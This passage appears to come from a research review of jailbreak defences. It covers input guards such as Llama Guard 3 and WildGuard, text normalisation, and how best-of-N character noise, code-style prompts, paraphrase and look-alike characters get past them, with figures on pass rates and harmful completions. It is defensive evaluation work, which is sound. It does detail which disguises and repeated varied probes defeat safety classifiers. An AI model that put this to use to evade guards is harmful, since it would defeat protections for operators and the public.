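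Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, measured how well cleaning restores altered text. They used 2,160 documents from RAID, a large benchmark of human and AI-written texts with altered versions of each. Their cleaning procedure removes zero-width characters, replaces look-alike letters using a table of 47 pairs and applies NFKC. Before and after cleaning, they measured how much each altered text's three-character sequences overlapped with those of its source and checked whether the two texts matched exactly.

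| Alteration | Similarity before cleaning | Similarity after cleaning | Restored exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width characters | 0.000 | 0.999 | 97% |
| Look-alike letters | 0.118 | 0.988 | 31% |
| Synonyms | 0.689 | 0.688 | 0% |
| Paraphrase | 0.504 | 0.504 | 0% |

Cleaning almost completely reverses the two character disguises, zero-width characters and look-alike letters, but does not reverse changes of wording. After cleaning, the nine detectors caught as many AI-written texts with zero-width characters as unaltered ones, and between 86% and 104% as many with look-alike letters. Synonyms stayed effective because cleaning cannot recover the original words. They cut the detection rate of Binoculars, one of the stronger detectors, from 74% to 30%.

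The row for look-alike letters also shows that normalisation can nearly restore a text without making it identical to its source. Only 31% of those documents matched exactly, mainly because the attack has two substitutes for the capital "I" and the table of 47 pairs covers one of them. This may hardly affect a detector, but a gate can guarantee one verdict per request only if the normalised texts are identical. A classifier will usually give the same verdict to two prompts that differ by one leftover character, but it could give different ones.

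None of these papers tests best-of-N's scrambling. The closest case is RAID's ordinary misspellings, which Shill and Nandi's cleaning did not correct. Similarity to the source was 0.991 both before and after cleaning.

### Normalising the training data

An operator who trains or retrains a classifier also has to decide whether to normalise the training data. Mady, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, tested this with another detector of AI-written text. Their normaliser resembles Shill and Nandi's but also strips accents and standardises quotation marks and dashes. They trained one model on normalised text and one on raw text, then tested both on RAID's hidden test set of 672,000 texts, with and without the normaliser. The table gives the share of AI-written texts each combination caught when it wrongly flagged 1% of human-written ones.

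| Training text | Text at detection | AI-written texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised | Raw | 79.48% |
| Normalised | Normalised | 94.52% |
| Raw | Raw | 93.78% |
| Raw | Normalised | 96.57% |

Normalising text at detection helped both models, but normalising the training data hurt performance, whether or not the detector later received normalised text. This happened because RAID contains many altered copies of each document, and normalisation turned some of those copies back into exact duplicates, which the training pipeline then discarded. In a sample of 1,892 rows, 1,223 distinct texts remained, a collapse rate of 35.4% by Zhang and colleagues' formula. That collapse would be useful in a defence, but here it removed examples that teach a model to recognise disguised text.

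The normalised training set was therefore also smaller, and the experiment does not separate the effects of its size and its content. Each figure comes from a single training run, and three runs of one arrangement with different random seeds varied by 10.68 points. The table's gaps of 14 and 15 points exceed this variation. Its gaps of two or three points fall within it, although they were in the same direction in a second set of four models that Mady and colleagues trained with extra hand-made features.

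Nearly all the benefit of normalising text at detection came from catching AI-written texts disguised with look-alike letters or zero-width characters. For the model trained on raw text, normalising raised the detection rate from 85.78% for look-alike letters and 73.80% for zero-width characters to 96.98% for both, the same as for unaltered text. Mady and colleagues' abstract reports a far bigger improvement, from 11.05% and 1.12%, but those starting figures belong to the model trained on normalised text, so the comparison changes the training as well as the detection step. Several commercial detectors also score above 99 on RAID, including its disguised texts, though their makers have not released the models.

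For a gate, these results favour putting a normaliser in front of a ready-made classifier trained on ordinary text, which is the setup an operator gets by default. Anyone who retrains the classifier should leave the disguised examples in the training data unnormalised.

### What merging costs

Every step added to a normaliser enlarges the classes of text it treats as identical, so they include more of an attacker's variants but also more texts that really differ. A function that replaced every prompt with an empty string would have the highest possible collapse rate but leave the classifier nothing to classify. The collapse rate should therefore be reported with a measure of how much ordinary text the normaliser changes.

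Shill and Nandi compared their table of 47 look-alike letter pairs with the Unicode Consortium's full list, which has 1,861 entries that map to ordinary keyboard characters. On RAID, the short table reversed 99.3% of the attack's substitutions and the full list reversed 99.9%. The short table also altered 2.8% of the undisguised documents, and the full list altered 15.3%. Some of those changes were errors, such as turning a look-alike of capital "I" into a lowercase "l". With the full list, four of the nine detectors wrongly flagged more human-written documents as AI-generated, but none did with the short table.

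The short table did well on RAID because Shill and Nandi had written it to cover the characters RAID's attack uses. On a second benchmark, DetectRL, it reversed only 61.8% of substitutions, while the full list reversed 98.0%. A short table is thus safe and effective against substitutions its author has seen, but an attacker who can try a hundred variants has a good chance of finding a character it lacks.

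The other steps lose information too. NFKC turns "2⁵" into "25". Case folding merges "US" with "us" and "Polish" with "polish", and in most programming languages it can make two different variables look the same. Python uses the spaces at the start of a line to group commands, so collapsing them can change what a program does or stop it running. Removing zero-width characters alters many Persian words, which use one to control how letters join. Replacing look-alike characters with a table designed for English turns Russian sentences into a mixture of Cyrillic and Latin letters.

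Accents raise the same problem in Polish, where "sąd" is a court and "sad" is an orchard. A normaliser that stripped accents would merge the two words, and one that restored missing accents would have to guess which word was meant. Górski and colleagues chose not to restore accents, partly for this reason and partly because their classifier handled unaccented text almost as well, with an F1 of 0.486 against 0.496 for accented text.

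Normalising English prose can do very little harm to a detector's accuracy. Mady and colleagues ran their detector with and without the normaliser on two benchmarks that contain no character disguises, and its accuracy scores were identical to four decimal places. They tested only English and leave open whether the method would work for other alphabets.

How much the losses matter depends on which component receives the normalised text. A classifier can probably still recognise a request for malware with all capitals and line breaks removed, but a target model asked to find the bug in a Python program needs the program as the user wrote it.

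### The order of normalising and checking

Software developers faced a similar problem long before chat models. Many programs check input for something forbidden and then convert it to a standard form. A forbidden input in an unfamiliar encoding can pass the check, and the conversion then turns it into what the check was supposed to stop. MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses lists this mistake as *CWE-180*, "Validate Before Canonicalize". OpenSSF's *CWE-180*, part of a coding guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, gives the example of a file path that leads out of the folder a user is allowed to see. A program that normalises the path before checking it can recognise the forbidden route however the user has encoded it.

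The equivalent mistake in a gate would be to classify the raw prompt but pass a normalised version to the target. The classifier would judge the disguised text, while the target would receive the request with part of its disguise removed. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by normalising the prompt first and giving the result to both the classifier and the target.

*CWE-180*, the entry on this weakness in the vulnerability database GCVE, also advises against decoding the same input twice, because the second decoding can produce something dangerous after the check has finished. For a gate, this means that nothing should alter the text between the classifier and the target. It is also a reason to make the normaliser stable, so that running it again changes nothing. A series of sensible steps is not necessarily stable. If a zero-width character separates a letter from its accent, NFKC cannot join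 them, and removing the zero-width character afterwards leaves a pair that a second run of NFKC would join. Applying NFKC again at the end fixes this, as does repeating the whole sequence until the text stops changing.

An operator who normalises first still has to choose which version the target receives. If it is the normalised version, the classifier has checked exactly the text that the target answers. But users lose capitals, layout and some symbols, and any harmful request that the classifier misses reaches the target in a slightly more readable form. If the target receives the original, honest users lose nothing, but the classifier has checked a different text, so any harmful meaning that depends on a distinction the normaliser erased reaches the target unchecked.

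One compromise is to classify both the raw and the normalised prompt, block it if either version looks harmful, and otherwise pass the original to the model. This closes part of the gap but requires a second classification and probably causes more refusals of harmless prompts. The difference between the two versions can also be evidence of an attack, since few honest users write text that a normaliser has to change heavily. Shill and Nandi mention a detector of AI-written text by Sai Teja and colleagues (2025) whose classifier takes the discrepancy between the raw and normalised text as an input.

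Zhang and colleagues' experiments cannot show whether it is better to send the target the normalised text or the original. Their normalising gate sends the normalised text to both the classifier and the target, and their gate without a normaliser sends the original to both. Any difference in results could therefore come from the text the classifier received or the text the target received. Separating these effects would require a third gate that classifies the normalised text but passes the original to the target.

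## What gets past the classifier and what then succeeds

The defence's second premise is that the classifier flags the normalised request as harmful, which it usually does when the request is plainly worded. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), an eight-billion-parameter guard of the Llama Guard type, placed in front of two chat models, blocked 98 of 100 plainly worded harmful requests.

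After normalisation, the classifier still receives scrambled text, a rewording or a programming task. Zhang and colleagues measured how often it missed the harm. With 100 draws of character noise per behaviour, at least one prompt got past WildGuard for 93 of their 100 behaviours. Llama Guard 3 was much better at blocking noise, but at least one paraphrased prompt got past it for 86 behaviours. The target model then refused many of the prompts it received, so attacks succeeded on fewer behaviours, but the most effective attack on each classifier still succeeded on more than half of the 100.

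### The three gates

Two of the gates normalise the prompt before classifying it, one with WildGuard and the other with Llama Guard 3. The third runs Llama Guard 3, as Meta released it, on the raw prompt. This let Zhang and colleagues check that their results did not depend on a normaliser they had written.

All three gates act on the classifier's label, with no adjustable threshold, so the figures below describe each classifier at one setting. Blocking on weaker suspicion would let fewer attacks through but refuse more harmless requests.

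Each test combines one gate, one attack and one target, with 100 draws on each of 100 behaviours, or 10,000 in total. For each draw, the gate's verdict shows whether it blocked the prompt, and the judge model, gpt-5-mini, classifies the target's reply as harmful or not.

Besides coverage, these records give two measures of the gate itself. The pass rate is the share of draws that the gate lets through. A behaviour is admitted if the gate lets through at least one of its draws, regardless of how the target responds.

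Other researchers draw similar distinctions. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models*, report a "pass guardrail rate" separately from the attack success rate, and count a jailbreak as successful only if the guard allows it and the target produces harmful content. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) measures admission under the name Risk@N, the share of malicious requests for which a guard allows at least one of the first N variants.

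### What each gate let through

The table shows the results with Llama-3.1-8B as the target. With no defence, character noise succeeded on 89 behaviours, the code-style attack on 95 and paraphrase on 69.

| Gate | Attack | Draws passed | Behaviours admitted, of 100 | Behaviours broken, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normaliser and WildGuard | Character noise | 44.7% | 93 | 78 |
| Normaliser and WildGuard | Code-style | 60.0% | 60 | 58 |
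| Normaliser and WildGuard | Paraphrase | 10.6% | 67 | 26 |
| Llama Guard 3 alone | Character noise | 2.6% | 53 | 16 |
| Llama Guard 3 alone | Code-style | 13.2% | 14 | 13 |
| Llama Guard 3 alone | Paraphrase | 30.6% | 86 | 52 |
| Normaliser and Llama Guard 3 | Character noise | Not reported | Not reported | 23 |
| Normaliser and Llama Guard 3 | Code-style | Not reported | Not reported | 6 |

The defence was meant mainly to stop character noise, but the version with WildGuard barely did. It let through nearly half of the noisy prompts and reduced the number of broken behaviours from 89 to 78. Llama Guard 3 alone reduced it to 16.

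Llama Guard 3 does much better than WildGuard against character noise and the code-style attack, but WildGuard does better against paraphrase. A real attacker can pick whichever attack works best, so it makes sense to compare each classifier's worst result. By that measure Llama Guard 3 is better, with 52 broken behaviours against WildGuard's 78.

Pass rates and admissions can differ greatly, because an attack's passing draws may be concentrated on a few behaviours or spread over many. The code-style attack sends one fixed prompt per behaviour. WildGuard passed 60.0% of these draws and admitted 60 behaviours, so it must have classified each prompt the same way every time. Llama Guard 3 was nearly as consistent, passing all 100 draws for ten behaviours, none for 86, and some for the other four.

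Character noise had the opposite pattern at Llama Guard 3, with a very low pass rate but many behaviours admitted by at least one noisy version. The classifier missed only 258 of 10,000 noisy prompts (2.6%), but those misses admitted 53 behaviours, over half of the total. If every behaviour had shared the same miss rate and the misses had been independent, about 93 would have been admitted. The actual number was much lower because the misses clustered, with 41 noisy versions getting through for one behaviour and none for some others.

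### Misspelling and rewording

WildGuard handles paraphrase better than character noise, while Llama Guard 3 handles character noise better. The number of texts cannot explain this difference, because both methods give the classifier about a hundred different texts per behaviour. Before the run, Zhang and colleagues predicted that paraphrase would get more behaviours past both classifiers than character noise would, but this was true only for Llama Guard 3.

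They do not establish the cause, but WildGuard's training may be part of it. Its disguised examples use tactics from real conversations, and training on these could help a model recognise harmful requests despite unusual wording without preparing it for scrambled letters.

Standard benchmarks don't show this difference. *RealGuard* (2026), a paper on a newer guard, reports that WildGuard catches 90.5% of harmful requests across its benchmarks and Llama Guard 3 catches 63.4%. An operator who relied on those figures would choose WildGuard and lose 78 behaviours to character noise instead of 16.

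Pinneri and Louizos (2025) provide separate evidence in *Guarding the Meaning* that Llama Guard 3 is sensitive to wording. They had a language model paraphrase a set of texts, kept the paraphrases that preserved the meaning, and checked whether any changed a guard's verdict. They grouped the original texts by whether the guard had rated them confidently unsafe, ambiguous or confidently safe. For the eight-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, at least one paraphrase reversed the verdict on half of the confidently unsafe texts, but on only 0.25% of the confidently safe ones. Averaged over the three groups, the rate was 44.5%, compared with 27.9% for IBM's Granite Guardian and 29.8% for Google's ShieldGemma.

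This asymmetry hurts defenders because rewording can make a harmful text look safe far more often than it makes a safe text look harmful. However, Pinneri and Louizos tested responses rather than prompts and did not include WildGuard, so their work supports only half of the comparison. They also partly fixed the weakness by training Llama Guard 3 to give all paraphrases of a text the same score, which lowered the average rate of reversals to 24.7% and slightly raised accuracy on a standard benchmark.

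The evidence on misspelling is less consistent. *PL-Guard* (Krasnodębska, Seweryn et al., 2025) tested both classifiers on 900 Polish texts, before and after adding one to 20 random errors to each text, such as swapped letters, keyboard slips and missing accents. WildGuard's F1 fell from 0.766 to 0.675 and Llama Guard 3's from 0.840 to 0.753. Both lost about nine points, so Llama Guard 3 was not noticeably more resistant to misspelling than WildGuard.

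The two experiments differ in several ways. Neither classifier officially supports Polish, and most of the material Krasnodębska and colleagues collected was answers written by language models. It may be especially important that the Polish test includes 200 harmless texts, whereas every request in Zhang and colleagues' test is harmful. If Llama Guard 3 tends to flag garbled text whether or not it is harmful, it would do very well on a test of only garbled harmful requests, but lose points when some of the garbled texts are harmless.

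Zhang and colleagues measured only attacks, so their results leave open whether Llama Guard 3 recognised the noisy requests or reacted to the noise itself. Scrambling harmless requests in the same way and counting how many the gate blocks would help settle this. On ordinary text, *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 correctly passed 94.8% of the prompts in PHTest, a test of how often guards refuse harmless requests, and that WildGuard passed fewer. If that holds for an operator's own traffic, Llama Guard 3 would refuse fewer honest users than WildGuard and stop more character noise.

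Changing to a newer guard may not remove these weaknesses. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guards from six developers, including Meta and Ai2, on 1,445 prompts. All ten were much less accurate on new attacks than on prompts from public benchmarks. The accuracy of Qwen3Guard-8B, the best overall, fell from 91.0% to 33.8%. Young suspects that the public prompts were in the guards' training data.

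*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) compares successive versions of Llama Guard by adding documents to each prompt, as a search-based assistant does, and checking whether the verdict changes. Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict on 24% of prompts, the most of any version, and nine in ten of those changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Llama Guard 3 changed its verdict least often on prompts, but the order was reversed on responses.

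A guard's success against one attack does not reliably predict its success against another. Alotaibi and Ahmed first attacked their guard with a genetic search, which placed combinations of stock sentences around each request and kept those that worked best. The search produced harmful answers for 74% of requests with no defence and 3% with the guard in place. They then let a language model rewrite its own prompts. This attack succeeded on 19% of requests with the guard in place, using one-thirtieth of the genetic search's budget.

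### From admission to a harmful answer

A prompt that passes the gate still has to get a harmful answer from the target. Zhang and colleagues call the share of admitted behaviours that end in a harmful answer the conversion, so that

behaviours broken = behaviours admitted × conversion

With Llama Guard 3 alone, character noise got 53 behaviours past the classifier, and 30% of them (16) were then broken. The code-style attack got 14 past, and 93% of them (13) were broken. The two attacks therefore broke almost the same number of behaviours, although noise got nearly four times as many past the classifier.

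The main reason is clear from the number of draws that reach the target. Dividing that number by the number of admitted behaviours gives the average number of chances the target had to fail on each behaviour.

| Gate | Attack | Passed draws per admitted behaviour | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 alone | Character noise | 5 | 30% |
| Normaliser and WildGuard | Paraphrase | 16 | 39% |
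| Llama Guard 3 alone | Paraphrase | 36 | 60% |
| Normaliser and WildGuard | Character noise | 48 | 84% |
| Llama Guard 3 alone | Code-style | 94 | 93% |
| Normaliser and WildGuard | Code-style | 100 | 97% |

Conversion rises with the number of surviving draws in every row. If each surviving noisy draw succeeded independently at the undefended rate of 11.3%, one draw would break a behaviour 11% of the time, five draws 45% of the time and 48 draws almost always. The measured conversions for five and 48 draws are lower. One reason is that the attacker cannot break some behaviours however many times they try. Another is that the average of five comes from a skewed distribution. When noise got a behaviour past Llama Guard 3, most often only one draw survived.

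An attack's success depends on its strength as well as on how many draws get past the classifier. Code-style prompts succeeded about half the time on the undefended target, so they would often succeed even with few draws.

The prompts that get past a classifier seem fairly ordinary, neither too garbled to work nor especially well crafted. With Llama Guard 3 alone, 23 of the 258 noisy prompts that passed (9%) got a harmful answer, compared with 11.3% without screening. With WildGuard, about 14% of the prompts that passed succeeded, against 15.0% for normalised prompts with no classifier. Code-style prompts succeeded somewhat less often after screening, at 39% with Llama Guard 3 against 50% undefended.

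Zhang and colleagues call a code-style prompt that gets past a strong classifier "already a strong attack", but passing the classifier doesn't make the prompt any stronger. The gate mainly changes how many prompts reach the model.

Much of the low coverage for noise at Llama Guard 3 is therefore due to refusals by the target model. The classifier admitted 53 behaviours, and Llama-3.1-8B refused 37 of them. An operator who kept the same gate but switched to a more compliant target would lose some of that protection.

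Conversion and coverage also depend on which judge labels the replies. When Zhang and colleagues had WildGuard label the same replies, the number of behaviours that noise broke behind Llama Guard 3 rose from 16 to 25, and conversion rose from 30% to 47%. The code-style attack still broke 13. With WildGuard as the gate, the number of behaviours broken rose from 78 to 86 for noise and from 58 to 59 for the code-style attack.

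They have good reasons to trust gpt-5-mini more, but limited evidence that its verdicts match people's. One author labelled 100 replies, and gpt-5-mini's verdicts matched those labels fairly well (a kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement). None of the 100 replies came from a best-of-N attack or from any of the target models in the gate tests.

Judges can overcount successful jailbreaks. In Biroli's study of best-of-N, people checked replies from a small Qwen model that a Granite judge had counted as jailbreaks and found only 14% of them harmful. For the HarmBench judge, the figure was 79%. Admission counts don't have this uncertainty because they come directly from the gate's log.

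### The same gates in front of other models

An input gate classifies each prompt before the target model runs, so its decisions should not depend on which model is the target. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by repeating the tests with Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, again with 10,000 draws for each combination. In the table, the numbers of broken behaviours for those two models are admissions multiplied by the conversion rate and rounded.

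| Gate | Target | Noise: admitted | Noise: conversion | Noise: broken | Code-style: admitted | Code-style: conversion | Code-style: broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normaliser and WildGuard | Llama-3.1-8B | 93 | 0.84 | 78 | 60 | 0.97 | 58 |
| Normaliser and WildGuard | Qwen2.5-7B | 93 | 0.68 | 63 | 60 | 0.97 | 58 |
| Normaliser and WildGuard | Gemma-2-9B | 93 | 0.37 | 34 | 60 | 0.98 | 59 |
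| Llama Guard 3 alone | Llama-3.1-8B | 53 | 0.30 | 16 | 14 | 0.93 | 13 |
| Llama Guard 3 alone | Qwen2.5-7B | 53 | 0.25 | 13 | 16 | 0.88 | 14 |
| Llama Guard 3 alone | Gemma-2-9B | 53 | 0.21 | 11 | 14 | 1.00 | 14 |

WildGuard admitted the same number of behaviours each time. Llama Guard 3 did too for noise, but its count varied by two for the code-style attack. Zhang and colleagues attribute that variation to randomness in the classifier's output, which fits with its inconsistent verdicts on four of the fixed prompts.

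Alotaibi and Ahmed found the same with different targets, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B. Three safeguards that examine only the prompt, including their guard model, each had the same block rate on both targets. Block rates differed for safeguards that read the target's internal activity, one of which blocked none of the genetic search's prompts on Vicuna and 49% on Llama 2. An operator who changes the target can therefore reuse earlier measurements of how many prompts an input gate admits, but has to measure again how many of the admitted prompts succeed.

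For the code-style attack, conversion hardly varied between targets. For character noise, it ranged from 0.21 to 0.84, depending on both the target and the gate. Gemma resists noise better than the other two models even without a defence, so it also refused more of what the gates let through. Every target converted less behind Llama Guard 3 than behind WildGuard, because so few draws got past Llama Guard 3. On Llama, about 48 draws per admitted behaviour got past WildGuard, but often only one got past Llama Guard 3.

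These differences rule out a simple ranking of the attacks. Character noise got more behaviours past both gates than the code-style attack did on all three targets. To see whether that advantage holds, Zhang and colleagues compare retention, the number of behaviours an attack breaks against a defence divided by the number it breaks with no defence. Noise retained more than the code-style attack in four of the six combinations of gate and target, but the margin was wide only for Llama behind WildGuard (0.88 against 0.61). The code-style attack retained more on Gemma behind WildGuard (0.61 against 0.55), and the two were almost equal on Qwen behind Llama Guard 3 (0.14 for noise and 0.15 for the code-style attack).

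The count also depends on using retention. Noise broke the most behaviours in only three combinations. On Gemma behind Llama Guard 3, noise broke 11 behaviours and the code-style attack broke 14, but noise had higher retention because it broke fewer behaviours without the defence. Retention measures how much of an attack a defence removes. An operator who wants to know how many harmful requests will get answers needs the number of broken behaviours.

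Some of the differences could also be due to chance. On Llama behind Llama Guard 3, noise broke 16 behaviours and the code-style attack broke 13. Both attacks broke six of these, noise alone broke ten, and the code-style attack alone broke seven. If the two attacks were equally strong, a split at least as uneven as ten to seven would occur by chance 63% of the time, so this result gives no reason to prefer either.

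An attacker who ran both attacks would have broken 23 behaviours, nearly 50% more than with noise alone. If both attacks are available, their ranking matters less, and the combined figure is a better guide to the risk than either result alone.

Zhang and colleagues corrected a fault in their code-style template partway through the project, and the gate results above come from the earlier version. When they ran Llama Guard 3 alone against the corrected template, the attack broke 9 behaviours on Llama, 9 on Qwen and 10 on Gemma, instead of 13 or 14. They advise against comparing figures from different rounds of testing, because results for the same test can vary by a few behaviours between rounds.

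### Llama Guard 3 with and without the normaliser

Zhang and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 with and without the normaliser. With it, noise broke 23 behaviours on Llama instead of 16, and the code-style attack broke 6 instead of 13. But the two gates also send the target different texts, so Zhang and colleagues do not attribute the difference to normalising what the classifier reads.

With noise, adding the normaliser to the classifier raised the share of draws that succeeded from 0.23% to 1.60%, about a sevenfold increase. Changes in the target's answers can hardly explain all of that, because normalising without a classifier raised the share by only a third, from 11.3% to 15.0%. If 15% of the prompts that passed the normalising gate succeeded, the gate must have passed about 11% of all prompts, compared with 2.6% for Llama Guard 3 alone.

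This estimate is rough, because the 95% interval for the 1.60% runs from 0.7% to 2.8% and the prompts that passed may have belonged to behaviours that break easily. Still, it suggests that normalising the noisy prompts made Llama Guard 3 more likely to pass them. Case folding removes random capitals, which are an obvious sign that something is wrong with a prompt, but leaves the scrambled words. If the classifier had been reacting partly to the capitals, the normaliser would have removed useful evidence.

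For the code-style attack, the change went the other way, from 13 behaviours down to 6. The normaliser alone made little difference to how the target handled these prompts, so the drop probably came from the classifier blocking more of them. Removing capitals and line breaks makes a program look less like a program, which may make the request inside it easier to recognise. However, the intervals overlap, at 7 to 20 and 2 to 11 behaviours.

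Counting how many of the stored prompts the classifier passes with and without normalisation would show directly whether normalisation changed its verdicts. This requires no new attack and no judge.

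## Why a gate weakens as attempts accumulate

The defence's third premise is that one form of a request gets one verdict, so further attempts gain nothing. Zhang and colleagues found that both classifiers nearly always repeated their verdict when the attacker resent a prompt unchanged, which largely supports the first half of this premise. But each new prompt got a separate verdict, and the normaliser merged none of the best-of-N prompts, so an attacker with 100 draws had 100 chances to get a wrong verdict.

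### Resent prompts and new prompts

The code-style attack directly tests consistency because it sends the same text 100 times. Without the normaliser, Llama Guard 3 always passed 10 behaviours, always blocked 86, and passed the other four in about 79 of 100 draws on average. Switching off the classifier's random sampling would probably give each of these four a steady verdict too, though for most of them it would probably be "safe".

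Character noise gave a very different pattern. Among the 53 behaviours it got past Llama Guard 3, the number of passing draws per behaviour ranged from 1 to 41 and was most often 1.

Repetition also helped the character-noise attack far more than the code-style attack. With one draw per behaviour, the code-style attack would get about 13 behaviours past the classifier on average, and character noise would get two or three. After 100 draws, the code-style attack had got 14 past and character noise 53.

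Zhang and colleagues explain this by proposing that an attacker's power against a gate depends on the number of probes, not the number of draws (N). A probe is a draw that gives the attacker a fresh decision from the gate. A consistent classifier returns the same decision when a prompt is resent, so the code-style attack makes only one probe per behaviour however many draws it uses, while character noise can make up to 100.

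A gate weakens as attempts accumulate even if the classifier always gives the same verdict on the same text, because the attacker's program scrambles the text randomly on each attempt. Switching off the classifier's sampling therefore doesn't defend against character noise.

### How unevenly the risk falls

If every noisy prompt had had the same 2.6% chance of passing, Llama Guard 3 would have admitted about 93 behaviours instead of 53. Most behaviours would have had between one and four passes, and the highest count would probably have been seven or eight. In the real data, 47 behaviours had no passes and one had 41.

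The classifier's misses are therefore concentrated on certain requests, much as the failures of undefended models are. A low average pass rate can hide a few requests for which the gate hardly works. Compounding that average over repeated attempts also overstates how many requests an attacker will eventually get through.

The 47 behaviours with no passes may still be vulnerable to an attacker who makes more attempts. A behaviour whose noisy versions pass 1% of the time has a 37% chance of showing no passes in 100 draws, but almost no chance of showing none in 1,000. For any one behaviour, 100 blocked draws are compatible with a true pass rate of up to about 3%, using the usual 95% confidence limit.

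Many behaviours passed the gate exactly once. If the attacker had stopped after 50 draws, each of these would have had an even chance of not being admitted. The number of admitted behaviours was therefore still rising when the experiment ended.

### Fresh answers from the target

An attacker can gain from repetition even with only one probe. Once a prompt passes the gate, the target generates a new response on each draw, and at temperature 1 it may refuse several times and then comply. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a second channel, separate from probing the gate. An input gate cannot close this channel because it does not affect how the target answers a prompt that has passed.

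A simple model shows how the channels differ. Suppose that a share q of the possible prompts for a behaviour passes the gate, and that the target gives a harmful answer to any passing prompt with probability r. An attacker who sends a new prompt on each of N draws succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − qr)^N

An attacker who picks one prompt at random and resends it succeeds with probability

q × [1 − (1 − r)^N]

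With q = 0.1 and r = 0.5, both attackers have a 5% chance of success on a single draw. After 100 draws, the first attacker's chance of at least one success is 99%, while the second's is only 10%, because the gate has a 90% chance of blocking the second attacker's chosen prompt, and a blocked prompt stays blocked on every draw. The second attacker needs new prompts, not just new answers, to raise that chance above 10%.

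The code-style attack on the gate with the normaliser and WildGuard behaved much like the second attacker. It broke 26% of behaviours on the first draw, 53% within 10 draws and 58% within 100. WildGuard admitted the same 60 behaviours throughout, but its decision alone did not determine whether each draw succeeded. One behaviour broke on at least 95 draws, and another 57 broke on between 1 and 94, with a median of 39 successes. The remaining 42 never broke, because WildGuard blocked 40 of them and the target never answered the other two harmfully.

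Biroli separates the same two channels in undefended models, using N for the number of altered prompts and M for the number of replies to each. In the trap model, another reply to the same prompt at first helps the attacker as much as a new prompt, but it helps less once M reaches a level that depends on the target. The fitted level is about two replies for Llama-3.1-8B and about 15 for Gemma-2-9B. Most of these runs added noise to the model's internal representation of the text, so the exact numbers may not apply to spelling noise.

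The published best-of-N attack samples only one reply per altered prompt. This limits the attack more when a gate is in place, because few prompts pass and each gets only one try. Noise got 53 behaviours past Llama Guard 3, and the attack succeeded on 16 of them. It might have succeeded on more if it had sampled further replies to the prompts that passed, so 53 is the more cautious estimate of an operator's risk.

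### Protection at one draw and at 100

Retention is the ratio of defended to undefended coverage, where 0 means complete protection and 1 means none. Comparing it at different numbers of draws shows how a gate's protection changes. Zhang and colleagues report the ratios for WildGuard at one and 100 draws, and the other values in the table are calculated from their coverage figures. All values are for Llama-3.1-8B.

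| Gate | Attack | 1 draw | 10 draws | 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normaliser and WildGuard | Character noise | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Normaliser and WildGuard | Code-style | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Normaliser and Llama Guard 3 | Character noise | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Normaliser and Llama Guard 3 | Code-style | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Llama Guard 3 alone | Character noise | 0.02 | Not reported | 0.18 |
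| Llama Guard 3 alone | Code-style | 0.10 | Not reported | 0.14 |

On a single draw, WildGuard appears to cut the success of both character noise and the code-style attack by nearly half. By 100 draws, it has lost most of its effect on character noise but much less of its effect on the code-style attack. Llama Guard 3 alone stops 98% of the successes noise would otherwise have on one draw, but the share it fails to stop grows ninefold over 100 draws. A gate that weakens quickly can still be worth having, since Llama Guard 3 remains a better defence against noise than WildGuard at every point in the table.

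Before running the tests, Zhang and colleagues recorded a prediction that the ratio for the code-style attack would be flat, because an attacker with only one probe has nothing to search for. The ratio at the WildGuard gate instead rose by 0.08, and they report the prediction as refuted. The rise for character noise was four times as large, at 0.32, so they now claim that the number of probes determines how fast protection decays.

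They attribute the smaller rise to the second channel, but this explanation needs an extra step. Fresh answers also help an attacker who faces no gate, so they raise both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio. If the 60 behaviours that WildGuard admitted had been typical of the whole set, and the target had answered them as it did without a defence, the ratio would have stayed close to 0.60 across all draws.

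The success rate started lower because the admitted prompts were slightly less effective than average, succeeding on about 44% of the draws that passed, compared with 50% for all code-style prompts without a defence. Either WildGuard blocked some of the easier behaviours or normalising the text made the target a little less compliant. This difference soon becomes negligible with repeated draws, because a prompt that works 44% of the time is almost as certain to succeed within 10 draws as one that works 50% of the time. The table fits this explanation, as nearly all the rise comes in the first 10 draws.

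The prediction of a flat ratio was therefore wrong, though it was nearly right about the gate. WildGuard let through no additional code-style behaviours as the draws accumulated. With Llama Guard 3 behind the normaliser, the ratio was flat, but this result rests on only six broken behaviours.

Character noise is different because its ratio rises with admissions. WildGuard would admit about 45 behaviours on a single noisy draw and admitted 93 within 100 draws. It also hardly slowed the attacker. For behaviours that broke at all, the median number of draws to a first success was about 17 with the gate and 13 without it.

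### Which changes count as probes

The paraphrase attack shows that a new prompt and a probe are different things. It sends about as many distinct prompts as character noise does, but it got 26 fewer behaviours past WildGuard and 33 more past Llama Guard 3.

Zhang and colleagues therefore narrow their definition of a probe to a draw that changes something the particular classifier responds to. A classifier that ignored capital letters would give the same verdict on every capitalisation of a sentence, so a thousand of them would count as one probe. The number of probes depends on both the attack and the classifier, and it can't be worked out from the prompts in advance. This makes the idea better at explaining a result than at predicting one, so an operator has to run the attack against the classifier and count the prompts that get through.

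An attacker can probe Llama Guard 3 by rewording a text. Pinneri and Louizos found that paraphrases reversed its verdict on half of the responses it had confidently rated unsafe. Rewriting in styles such as legal jargon and pirate talk reversed 58% of such verdicts. The researchers' retraining method, which teaches a guard to give all paraphrases of a text the same score, lowered the figure for these styles to 37%, so an attacker who reworded a text would still often get a different verdict.

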